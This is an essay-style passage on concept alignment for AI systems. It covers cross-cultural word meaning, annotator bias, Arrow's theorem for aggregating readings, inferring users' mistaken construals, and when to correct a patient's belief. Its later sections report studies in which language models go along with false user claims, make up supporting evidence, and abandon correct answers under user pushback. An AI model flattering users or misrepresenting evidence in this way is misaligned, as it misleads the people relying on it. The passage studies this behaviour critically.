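In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They represented each word by a list of numbers computed from Wikipedia, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", they took the English words closest to "beautiful" and checked whether their French translations were as close to "beau". Often they were not. "Colourful", "love" and "delicate" had similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51 to "beautiful", but their translations had similarities of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to "beau". They calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities, repeated the calculation starting from the French words closest to "beau", and averaged the two correlations to get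 the pair's alignment score.

Words for numbers, days, seasons and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. When the researchers compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average score was 0.53. Thompson and colleagues suggest that number and family words align well because they belong to tightly organised systems. For example, "five" and "ten" are related in the same way in any two languages that count in tens.

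Thompson and colleagues found no difference in how well words for concrete and abstract things align across languages. If people everywhere simply named the divisions they found in the world, the concrete words should align better. Lewis et al. (*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, 2023) did find that concrete meanings vary less, using texts in 35 languages. Both studies found that meanings differ more between cultures that are further apart. Thompson and colleagues measured cultural similarity with 92 non-linguistic traits. This similarity predicted alignment even after they controlled for geography and the history of the languages, and the link was strongest for words about food and drink.

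Similarity of use in Wikipedia is only a rough guide to meaning. The alignment scores correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words translate each other, and at 0.29 for Japanese and English. The low score for "feather" doesn't show that two speakers would disagree about which objects are feathers. But an interpreter that generalises by similarity may extend the same example to different cases depending on whose similarities it uses.

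Designers tend to get these judgments from a narrow group. According to Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, most annotators who provide human feedback come from the group psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Developers prefer annotators with similar backgrounds because they agree with each other more often, which makes the labels less noisy. In the paper's example, annotators in San Francisco might rate a direct, assertive answer as helpful while annotators in Tokyo find it impolite. A developer who recruits only in San Francisco will have less noisy labels, but they will reflect a narrower concept of helpfulness.

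A prior that a model learns from text can also favor some cultures' concepts over others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five GPT models with national surveys, in which the models' values closely resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Clash of Languages* (2026) studied 14 topics and found that the position models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. The gap between two languages could narrow or reverse from one topic to another, so no language had a fixed political lean. A user who asks for "a neutral summary of the pension debate" in two languages may therefore get different summaries, and a correction that works for one topic may make another worse.

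These are measurements of attitudes, and people can share a concept while holding different views about it. Two people may mean the same thing by "marriage" and disagree about who should be allowed to marry. But with words such as "neutral" and "fair", a person's attitudes help determine what they take the word to cover, so an interpreter that learns those attitudes also learns a particular reading of instructions that use the word.

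### Why English?

Suppose a designer ranks meanings by the length of their English definitions, so that anything with a short English name counts as natural. Williams raised several objections to this choice, but he was criticizing a theory of reference, so only some of them apply to an AI system that interprets instructions.

The most general objection to favouring properties that have English names is that the choice is arbitrary. The list could equally have come from French, Mandarin, or an English that had developed differently. The favoured properties have nothing in common except their place in an English dictionary. "Spork" would be a natural concept in the English of 2000 but not in that of 1900, and since Goodman added "grue" to the language, grue would now be as natural as green. Williams doubts that an occasional word like this would do much harm, and suggests leaving it off the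 list.

A mere list is a poor explanation in a theory of reference, but a designer can accept one if it works. A French speaker could still ask why the machine should understand English speakers more easily than her, and the designer ought to answer this complaint about fairness.

His example of "vert" shows what she would be complaining about. Suppose the French use "vert" roughly as English speakers use "green", but for a range of colours shifted slightly towards blue. English can define green in one word, but the shifted colour needs something like "green but not yellowish, or blue but greenish", which contains four connectives. A ranking based on English therefore biases the interpretation of "vert" towards green.

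The scoring formula from Lewis's theory, which subtracts a penalty for long definitions from fit, shows how large the effect is. Suppose a French decorator sorts 100 paint samples for a robot. Green predicts 95 of her choices and the shifted colour predicts all 100. If each of the four connectives in the shifted colour's definition subtracts two points, green scores 95 and the shifted colour scores 100 − 8 = 92, so the robot wrongly takes her to mean green. At the same rates, the two readings tie at 160 samples, and the robot gets her colour right only after that. If an English decorator means green, the robot understands her from the first sample. This objection applies in full to a design choice.

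Lewis's ranking was appealing partly because it made predictions. If rest mass is more natural than relativistic mass, then people who used "mass" without distinguishing the two were talking about rest mass. An English-based ranking predicts only that "mass" refers to mass, because English has only the word "mass". A designer faces the same difficulty whenever a user's word covers two things that the user has never had to tell apart. Adding "rest mass" and "relativistic mass" to the list makes it possible to express the choice, but the designer then relies on physicists for the concepts.

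Williams also imagines the Ectoplasmians, who live in a world made of stuff English has no words for. They could surely refer to the things around them, but a ranking built from English could not describe what they meant. Human users' concepts are never that far from English. The closest cases are probably trade terms, such as "raise", which miners use for a vertical shaft between two levels. English can define such a term, so a ranking only makes its meaning harder to reach. A concept bottleneck whose list has no entry for the shaft is much closer to the Ectoplasmian case, because it may have no way to represent the meaning.

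Two further objections matter to a theorist but not to a designer. The first is that English contains words such as "refers" and "true", so a theory that explains reference through English assumes part of what it is meant to explain. A designer can use these words without explaining them. The second is that a speaker can use "that" to pick out any property, however contrived, which would make every property as natural as green. A designer can leave "that" off the list.

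In his 2010 paper, Williams proposed three repairs to an English-based standard. We could filter out the words for reference and truth, supplement arbitrary distinctions with all similar ones, and refine away words that rest on confusion, such as the undivided "mass". Supplementing would help the French decorator, because the shifted colour would count as just as natural as green. But the more people's concepts the list treated equally, the less the prior would help each of them. If the list held 32 neighbouring shades, all equally natural, and each observation doubled the odds on the right one against each of the others, the interpreter would need five observations to make the right shade about as probable as all the others together.

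He also compares choosing a starting language to choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either convention works as long as everyone follows it. *Radical parochialism about reference* (Gamester and Williams, 2022) gives an example of a choice that really is harmless. One community says that the length of a table is 6.6 and another says that it is 2, because the first measures in feet and the second in metres. They describe the same table, and only convenience favours either way of talking. Choosing between green and vert is different because it changes which tin of paint the robot fetches.

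### Averages and majorities

A designer who doesn't want to favour one group could average everyone's judgments. For a single quantity this may be a fair compromise. If people's cut-offs for an "old" draft range from 10 to 14 months, hardly anyone will mind 12. Averaging works badly when people fall into groups. According to Duan and Lupyan, 55% of the people in Marti and colleagues' study said that a seal is more like a penguin than a whale. Suppose those people rated the seal's similarity at 0.9 to a penguin and 0.1 to a whale, and the other 45% did the reverse. The average is 0.54 for the penguin and 0.46 for the whale. An interpreter using those numbers would treat the two as almost equally like a seal, which nobody thinks. Marti and colleagues cite a similar warning from Tucker and Messick in 1963 that the "average person" in a study may not resemble any of its participants.

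Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its share of the annotators. Sahoo and colleagues describe a procedure that gives annotators more weight the more they agree with the rest. Suppose 80% of annotators use "polite" in one way and 20% in another, and each annotator's weight is proportional to the share of annotators who agree with her. The minority then has 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 units of weight and the majority has 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the minority has about 6% of the total. Averaging also keeps any bias that the annotators share, whatever their weights.

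Taking a vote on each feature of a concept can also produce a concept that nobody has. Suppose three people disagree about what counts as smoking a cigarette:

| | Puffs without inhaling | Unfinished cigarettes | Hand-rolled cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Count | Count | Don't count |
| Ben | Count | Don't count | Count |
| Carla | Don't count | Count | Count |
| Majority | Count | Count | Count |

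Each of the three excludes something, but their majority answers exclude nothing, so an assistant that used those answers to find the smokers in a clinic's records would apply a broader concept than any of the three. As the number of features grows, it becomes more likely that nobody holds the majority's concept. If two-thirds of people took the majority side on each of 36 questions, and their answers were independent, only about one person in two million would match the majority on all of them. Real answers are correlated, so the true proportion would be higher.

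Voting on whole readings avoids these composites, but it runs into the circle that Williams found when he ranked interpretations word by word. In his example, three words rank three interpretations of a language from most to least natural:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rock" | A | B | C |
| "Tree" | B | C | A |
| "Human" | C | A | B |

If each word counts as one vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the order of the comparisons decides the result. C wins if the designer first compares A with B and then compares the winner with C. A wins if the designer starts with B and C, and B wins if the designer starts with C and A.

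The same thing can happen with people. Suppose three colleagues share an assistant that clears out "old drafts", which could mean drafts more than a year old, drafts that a later version has replaced, or drafts that nobody has opened lately. If the colleagues rank these readings in the three orders in the table, then whichever reading the assistant adopts, there is another that a majority prefers.

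The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out, he imposed conditions that seem reasonable for any method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking:

- The method works for any rankings that people might have.
- The result is always a ranking and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
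- The group's preferences do not simply follow one person's.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

No method meets all of these conditions except in the simplest cases, such as a choice between two options. Majority voting fails the second. A designer therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

Giving up the last one allows a points system. Suppose five users each give two points to their favourite reading and one to their second choice. Three of them rank the readings A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. If the designer removes C, which nobody ranked first, A beats B by three votes to two. This is awkward for an interpreter that generates its own list of readings, because adding a reading that nobody ranks first can change which of the others it acts on.

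Giving up the first condition instead is sometimes reasonable. If the readings of "old" are six months, one year and two years, people will usually prefer the one nearest their own idea of old and rank the others by distance. If everyone does this, nobody puts one year last, so the circle can't arise, and the reading favoured by the person in the middle beats every other. Circles need not be common even without this kind of order. Three people ranking three readings at random would produce a circle one time in 18.

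Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem is to collect ratings instead of rankings, since his conditions concern only rankings. Lewis's lengths of definition serve as ratings for words, because one can add the lengths and compare the totals. People's ratings are harder to compare. If Ana gives her favourite reading 9 out of 10 and Ben gives his a 6, Ana may care more, or she may just use higher numbers.

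Williams was unsure whether the first and last of Arrow's conditions made sense for rankings of naturalness. He later added a note that Hansen and Morreau had argued that a version of the theorem does cause problems for such rankings. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) considers the related problem of ranking scientific theories by several criteria. In his simplified model, some patterns of rankings can't occur, so Arrow's original theorem does not apply. But variants of the theorem need only a sufficiently varied set of rankings, which his model provides.

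### Experts

Instead of taking a vote, a designer could ask experts what a word means. This works well for words such as "gold", where most users want whatever a chemist would call gold. It doesn't work for "old" in "old drafts", because nobody is an expert on which drafts are old. The designer must also know which experts to ask. Murthy and colleagues give the example of "trial", which means different things to a psychologist running an experiment, a doctor testing a drug and a lawyer in court. In the case of the uninspected whale oil, the anatomists and the oil merchants were both experts, and the jury followed neither.

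Relying on experts also makes the prior a worse match for the concepts of most people who will use it. An interpreter that used a botanist's concept of a nut would have harmed the dinner guest with the allergy. If a designer has experts define the categories and uses ordinary usage to determine when they apply, the interpreter must still be able to tell whether a given user means the expert's concept or the ordinary one. That depends on the setting and the purpose of the instruction, so the expert's concept can only be one of several candidates.

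### Each user's own concepts

The obvious choice is the concepts of whoever gives the instruction. If the French decorator says "vert", the robot should fetch what she calls vert. The instruction is hers, and using her concepts removes most of the unfairness.

It is hard to find out what a user's concepts are. Marti and colleagues needed 36 different questions for a single word. At that rate, covering the 1,010 meanings in Thompson and colleagues' study would take 36,360 questions per user, or about 50 hours at five seconds each. An interpreter that tried to learn every user's concepts from scratch would also lose the head start that a prior is supposed to provide.

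People communicate with each other without doing this. In a second experiment, Murthy and colleagues had pairs of people play a game with four words on the screen. One player saw which word was the target and sent the other a colour as a clue. After each guess, both players learned whether it was right. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. When the words had widely shared colour associations, the 107 pairs started at about 67% accuracy and reached 91% by the sixth round. When people's associations varied more, the pairs started at 54% and reached 78%.

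The players could communicate without identical associations by working out temporary conventions. Murthy and colleagues think this was possible because people are uncertain about what others will mean and adjust quickly. This is a strong argument against the view that differences between concepts make a shared interpreter hopeless. But even with feedback after every guess, the pairs with more varied associations still failed more than one time in five at the end. An assistant that deletes the wrong drafts may not get feedback until someone needs one of them.

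Duan and Lupyan tested communication without conversation. One group of people wrote three clues for each of 20 words, and others later tried to guess the words. Guessers did better when they judged similarity more like the clue-writer did. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and it depended on how people judged man-made objects, not animals. It fits the view that differing concepts cause more misunderstanding when people can't talk, because conversation repairs much of it.

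An interpreter can copy the players' uncertainty by holding several priors at once. Instead of blending everyone's concepts into one average, the designer keeps a separate prior for each group of users, along with a probability that the present user belongs to it. If *D* is what the interpreter has observed of her and *g* stands for a group, then

$$P(\text{reading}\mid D)=\sum_g P(g\mid D)\,P(\text{reading}\mid g, D)$$

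The advantage of a mixture of priors over an average is that the interpreter can learn about one of a user's concepts from what the user does with another. Duan and Lupyan found that some people judge similarity mainly by kind, while others give more weight to whether things occur together. When asked whether a train is more like a motorcycle or a platform, people who judge by kind tend to say a motorcycle. Among 80 people, those who went by kind when judging animals also tended to do so when judging objects, with a correlation of 0.33.

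Suppose a user asks a photo archive for "seals and similar animals", and 45% of users group things by kind and would want whales, while 55% group by habitat and would want penguins. This user has already sorted some pictures, putting trains with motorcycles. If 80% of people who group by kind would do that, and 40% of people who group by habitat, her choice doubles the odds that she groups by kind, and the probability that she wants whales rises from 45% to 62%. Another clue of the same strength would raise it to 77%. The interpreter can therefore use how she sorts vehicles to infer what she means by "similar" to a seal. With a correlation of only 0.33, real clues would probably be weaker.

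A mixture also lets the system infer an unusual user's concept. If only one user in a hundred has her concept, the odds against it start at 99 to 1, and seven observations that each double the odds in its favor will make it the more probable reading. If a majority rule had excluded her concept from the prior, no number of observations would lead the system to it.

The designer still has to choose the groups. Language is an obvious but coarse way to divide people. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), which compares four recent models with the World Values Survey, treats Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as separate cases, although its questions for all three are in Arabic. Countries are coarse too, since Marti and colleagues found many variants of "finch" within the United States alone. Groups based on how people answer fit the evidence better, and using them avoids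 stereotyping a user by assuming that she thinks like her compatriots.

A mixture does not settle what to do when one action has to serve several people. The assistant may know exactly what each of the three colleagues with the shared folder means by an old draft, but it has to either delete a file for all of them or keep it for all of them. It therefore needs a voting rule, a person in charge or a more cautious action, such as moving the files to an archive. When there is only one user, the better the mixture works, the more fully the interpreter adopts her concepts, including the mistaken ones.

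## Correcting users when their concepts are wrong

Even if an AI system learns a user's concepts perfectly, it still has to decide what to do when one of them is wrong. Suppose a patient with a cold asks an AI medical assistant for antibiotics. Antibiotics kill bacteria but have no effect on viruses, which cause colds. The patient thinks of antibiotics as medicines that kill germs, and she doesn't distinguish between viruses and bacteria.

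When a user asks for antibiotics to cure her cold, the assistant has to work out that she means drugs such as penicillin and believes they will cure it. It then has to decide whether to accept that belief, in which case it would predict that the pills will work. Finally, it has to order the pills, refuse them or do something else. A good doctor attributes the belief to her without accepting it. An interpreter with a human prior can fail to keep these steps separate. If it represents viruses as similar to bacteria, it may predict that the pills will work, much as it might predict that dolphins have gills.

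### Attributing, accepting and acting

It is hard to tell what a patient believes from a request for antibiotics, because people ask for them for different reasons. *Interacting factors associated with Low antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections*, a Swedish study, found that most patients knew antibiotics work against bacteria, but almost half wrongly thought they work against viruses too. In *A mixed methods study to understand patient expectations for antibiotics*, 19.5% of the people surveyed would expect antibiotics for a cold or flu, although they generally knew what the drugs do. The researchers suspect a long-standing custom of not leaving the doctor empty-handed. Patients interviewed for *Revisiting patient expectations and experiences of antibiotics* often described the drugs as something to "shift" an illness or boost the immune system, which is a vaguer idea than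 killing germs. An assistant that answered every request by explaining what a virus is would often correct a mistake the patient had not made.

An interpreter needs to store a user's beliefs separately from its own to avoid accepting her mistakes. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) illustrates this with a short program about a box that is labelled as candy but contains a pencil. The program has one variable for what is in the box and another for what a friend thinks is in it, so it correctly predicts that the friend will guess candy. A cut-down version of the programming language cannot represent what someone else thinks. The closest program in that version gives the friend direct access to the true contents, so it would predict that the friend will guess a pencil.

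A medical assistant with the same limitation would have to assume that the patient knows whatever it knows. Since it knows that antibiotics don't cure colds, it would conclude that she wants them for some other reason. It could otherwise make sense of her request only by adopting her belief that antibiotics cure colds.

A system has more choice in how it acts on a request than in how it interprets it. According to *Risks of use and non-use of antibiotics in primary care*, prescribers handle requests for antibiotics mainly by asking what patients expect, explaining the facts and giving delayed prescriptions, which patients can use later if they don't improve. A doctor can do any of these without sharing the patient's concept of an antibiotic.

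### Alice and the unlocked doors

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that a program can model a person's mistaken picture of a situation without sharing it. They call such a picture a construal. People plan with simplified construals because it takes less effort, but these construals sometimes leave out something that matters.

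In their example, Alice wants a cup of coffee and will always choose a bakery over a fast-food restaurant if she thinks she can get there. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked. She therefore goes to the fast-food restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

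That observer is using standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. If ζ is the path Alice took, *R* is what she values and *T* is how the city really works, the observer computes

$$P(R\mid \zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,T)\,P(R)$$

Rane and colleagues replace the true city with the city as Alice construes it, written *T̃*, and infer both unknowns together:

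$$P(R,\tilde T\mid \zeta)\propto P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T)$$

A small calculation shows the difference this makes. Suppose Alice goes for coffee in three neighbourhoods. In one, she can reach the bakery from the street, and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes for fast food. Suppose that on any trip there is a 5% chance that she does the opposite of what we would predict from her wishes and beliefs.

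| What Alice prefers | Does she know about the doors? | Predicted choices | Probability of what she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery every time | 0.2% |
| Bakery | No | Bakery once, fast food twice | 85.7% |
| Fast food | Yes | Fast food every time | 4.5% |
| Fast food | No | Fast food every time | 4.5% |

The standard observer considers only the two rows in which she knows about the doors. If those rows start out equally probable, it ends up 95% confident that she prefers fast food. An observer that starts with all four rows equally probable ends up 90% confident that she prefers the bakery and 95% confident that she doesn't know about the doors. Its own belief that the doors are unlocked doesn't change.

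The observer needs to see the trip to the bakery she could reach from the street. From the other two trips alone, it would put the chance that she prefers the bakery at one in three, because a preference for fast food would explain them just as well as a mistake about doors. Similarly, a patient who asks for antibiotics might believe they cure colds or might just want to leave with something. Her doctor could find out by telling her they won't help and seeing whether she still wants them.

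Rane and colleagues tested the idea in three simple grid mazes, called gridworlds. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and blocks three squares wide that served as buildings. Some blocks had lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. The researchers simulated walkers who preferred either goal and who either understood notches or treated every block as solid, which gave twelve paths across the three mazes. When the walker understood notches, the joint model did as well as the standard one. In the hard case, the walker preferred the pink goal but did not understand notches, and so reached it in only one of the three mazes. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the standard model inferred with high confidence a preference for yellow.

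They then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether the walker had realised that notches were passable. In the hard case, 70% of participants identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Participants' judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the standard model's, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The researchers had told participants that notches are hard to see, that some walkers might not be paying attention to them, and that walkers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about a construal when someone has pointed it out, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

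The joint model had a similar advantage, because the researchers gave it both possible construals. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list like this would not be enough in real settings, which have countless more features. A medical assistant, for example, would need some idea of the mistakes patients make about medicine, which is a good reason to build human concepts into the part of the system that attributes beliefs.

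### How much a wrong construal can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on the harm that ignoring construals can do. Suppose one learner imitates Alice after estimating her construal and another after assuming that she sees the city as it is. If *v* is the total reward each then earns in the real city, the gap between them satisfies

$$\left|v_{\text{construal}}-v_{\text{standard}}\right|\le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\times \max_{s,a}\left\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\right\rVert_1$$

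Here γ is the discount, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and *R*max is the largest reward available at any step. The last term measures the mismatch between the real city and the construed one. For each action in each place, it adds up the differences between the real and construed probabilities of every outcome, then takes the largest total.

With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. Earning the maximum reward at every step forever would give a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the bound allows the learner to lose almost everything because of a small error. For example, the mismatch is 0.1 if Alice thinks a door opens 95% of the time when it always opens.

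Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that the worst case can occur. But it doesn't measure how common large gaps are, and a 5% doubt about one door would usually reduce the total earned very little. The bound stops being informative when the mistake is bigger. If Alice is certain that an open door is locked, the mismatch is 2 and the bound is 180, eighteen times the largest total anyone could earn. The bound shows why construals can matter, but the simulations are better evidence that they did matter in one kind of maze.

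### Charity, humanity and knowledge

The philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity tells an interpreter to prefer readings on which most of the speaker's beliefs are true. Applying it to one sentence at a time gives odd results. If a patient says that antibiotics kill viruses, which is false of penicillin but true of some antiviral drugs, a charitable assistant might decide that by "antibiotics" she means antivirals, and order those.

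Davidson applied charity to everything a speaker believes at once. The patient may also believe that penicillin is an antibiotic and that her dentist once gave her antibiotics for an abscess. Those beliefs would become false if "antibiotics" meant antivirals, which counts against that reading. But charity still counts every error against a reading, so it favours readings that explain errors away.

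*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a case from the philosopher Timothy Williamson in which interpreting someone so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true goes badly wrong. Alex thinks he can judge people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and decides that she has three particular traits, but she has none of them. Ceres, a woman in New Zealand whom he has never met, has all three. If "she" refers to Ceres, Alex has three true beliefs and only one false one, that she is in front of him. If "she" refers to Bea, only that last belief is true. An interpreter that maximises true beliefs would therefore choose Ceres, although Alex was obviously talking about Bea.

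Williamson instead favours the interpretation that gives the speaker the most knowledge. Alex can see Bea, so he knows that she is in front of him. Even if his beliefs about character were true of Ceres, they wouldn't be knowledge, because nobody can learn a stranger's character by looking at somebody else's face. Alex therefore has more knowledge if we take him to be talking about Bea. By the same principle, the patient's word "antibiotics" means the drugs that doctors have given her, because she knows a few things about them, and her belief about viruses is simply wrong.

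Richard Grandy had proposed a different replacement for charity, the principle of humanity, in 1973. On this principle, an interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world much as ours are, and should attribute the mistakes that a sensible person in the speaker's position would make. If the patient took antibiotics for her last two colds and was better within a week, it would be natural for her to credit the pills, even though the colds would have cleared up anyway. Prescribers interviewed for *Risks of use and non-use of antibiotics in primary care* described patients with this kind of history, and one said that doctors had misprescribed the drugs to many people in the past.

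Humanity and knowledge maximisation both let the assistant understand her request without agreeing with it. Knowledge maximisation requires the assistant to work out what she is in a position to know, while humanity requires it to predict which mistakes come naturally to people. For that it needs a good model of human concepts, which should include the biases and mistaken categories that would be harmful anywhere else in the system. Humanity also explains where her error came from, which helps anyone who wants to correct it.

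Cappelen and Dever change Williamson's principle. They choose the theory of what an AI system's outputs mean that gives the interpreter the most knowledge, because people use these systems to learn things. Their interpreter is a person, but if the roles were reversed, an AI assistant would choose the readings that taught it most. It would treat the patient's words as good evidence about her symptoms and expectations and poor evidence about viruses, which is sensible for a diagnosis. But she came to get better, and learning more about her is useful only if it helps her do so. Cappelen and Dever allow that interpreters with other interests may need other principles.

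### Models that go along with the user's mistake

Language models often fail to challenge false beliefs. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging in strength from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with evidence. They tested models that were current in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% for the strongest requests. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points and made the models' wrong answers more confident.

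Some of these failures may occur without the model believing anything false. A model asked for an article in favour of a false claim can write one without accepting the claim. The researchers read 240 failures by two of the models and found expressions of doubt in the reasoning for 57% of them. In 43%, the models used evidence selectively or misrepresented it, and in about 12% they made evidence up.

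*When helpfulness backfires*, published in 2025, tested models with illogical requests for medical information. The models complied even when they had the knowledge to recognise that the information was false. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with questions about aneurysms that had not burst. When the patient sounded anxious, the recommendations changed, and they mostly moved away from what a team of specialists had advised. An assistant can use a patient's fear to decide how to speak to her, but her fear is not evidence that an operation is safer.

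### Models that correct what they should only record

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, asked models questions of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is yes, whether or not *p* is true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that the published study tested 24 models on 13,000 questions, and that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. They tended to correct the false claim instead. This can do harm in psychiatry, where a doctor may need an accurate record of a patient's false beliefs to make a diagnosis.

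When the same models were asked what someone else, such as Mary, believes, their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. So they could represent a false belief, but often failed to do so when it was the user's.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the cause in ten open-weight models. When they replaced "believe" with other expressions, the gap in accuracy ranged from 50 points higher on true claims than on false ones for "I vaguely remember" to 14 points lower for "I seriously doubt". In a sample of the models' reasoning, 43% of answers consisted mainly of checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, these answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

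They then tested instructions to check the facts or not to check them. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no instruction, 37.2% when the models were told to check, and 80.7% when they were told not to. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models were mostly able to identify what the user believed, but were answering whether it was true instead. They also warn that telling models not to check could suppress corrections that users need. An assistant could avoid this conflict by recording what the patient believes before it checks the facts, and keeping both results.

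Checking the facts more often can also lead a system to correct users who are right. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested methods for finding false assumptions in users' questions. The methods that caught more false assumptions usually rejected more true ones as well, because the models tended to reject anything they could not confirm. The researchers also read 100 real questions that people had asked a chatbot and found a false assumption in only about 13.

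Those figures show how easily corrections can do more harm than good. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 94% of false assumptions in simple factual questions and accepted 76% of true ones. If 100 users each made one assumption and 13 of the assumptions were false, a system with those accuracies would correct about 12 users who were wrong and 21 who were right. On questions about cancer, the model accepted only 31% of true assumptions, so it would wrongly correct about 60 of the 87 users who were right.

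Whether these corrections do more good than harm depends on how much worse it is to miss a false assumption than to make a needless correction. It must be at least 1.7 times as bad in the first case and 4.8 times as bad in the cancer case. A dangerous belief about cancer treatment could easily meet that threshold. But patients who are often told that true things are false may stop listening to the corrections that matter.

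### Wrong concepts or training for approval?

Most of the evidence suggests that flattery has causes other than wrong concepts, so better concepts may not cure it. Models complied with medical requests that they had the knowledge to reject, and a single instruction removed much of the confusion between beliefs and facts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) found that models with 7 billion parameters could work out what a character believes from what the character could see, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did so without error. *When the market asks no price* describes work by Shiromani and colleagues in which models represented the correct answer internally but gave the answer that agreed with the user.

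The usual explanation for why AI systems agree with mistaken users is that they are trained for approval. Training could amplify raters' shared preference for being agreed with, just as it can amplify their preference for conventional answers. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most earlier evidence was observational and did not separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of the training method.

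Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared models from five families at different stages of training. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far this moved the odds between the model's own answer and the user's. A suggestion changes the answer only if it moves the odds further than the model's original lead. For example, a suggestion might cut one model's odds in favour of its own answer from 20:1 to 7:1, and another's from 400:1 to 20:1. Neither model changes its answer, so a test that counts only changed answers would miss that the second gave the suggestion far more weight.

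Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards the user's suggestion, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. So this kind of deference does not come from training for approval. Some of the shift is hardly deference, since mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

The models behaved differently when the user objected after they had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their correct answers. The later versions gave up more than half of their least confident answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. When the user's reply named a different answer, they switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. In three of the five families, the released models switched from very confident answers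 almost as often as from less confident ones, so they were not weighing the user's claim against what they had learned.

This tendency to give in comes only partly from training for approval. Tülu 3 models gave in most often after learning from example answers, and preference training then reduced the tendency. OLMo 2 models gave in more after each stage of training. These models were fairly small and chose among fixed answers without reasoning first, so the exact rates may not apply to today's larger systems.

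None of these experiments gave a model an explicit human prior, so they don't show how much such a prior would add. A direct test would train one copy of a model on laypeople's similarity judgments about diseases and another on doctors', keep everything else the same, and compare how often each corrected a patient. The effect should be largest with a hard prior. If a concept bottleneck's list contains "infection" but neither "viral" nor "bacterial", the system can't represent why antibiotics won't help a patient with a viral infection, so it would fail to correct her even without training to please her.

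### Whose categories a correction uses

To correct a user, a system needs a standard for what is correct, and that standard may be wrong or simply the system's own. Suzgun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o overrode a user's correct belief because the model's knowledge was out of date. A user who couldn't check the correction and accepted it would have given up a correct belief.

The objection is more serious if the system uses categories that people don't have. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a system that searches through medical records, weather data and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. The cause it identifies might not fit disease, violence or any other category we have. People could invent a word for that cause, but Cappelen and Dever point out that this would give them very little grasp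 of what the word meant. If a medical assistant refused antibiotics because a patient had "the wrong kind of infection", and only the assistant could recognise that kind, the patient would have to accept the explanation without being able to check it.

Some corrections impose a category for no good reason, as when the user's mistake would not affect what they do. If a patient calls her cold "flu", the assistant usually doesn't need to object, because people often use the word loosely and she will rest in bed either way. It should correct her if she is about to take a drug that works only against influenza.

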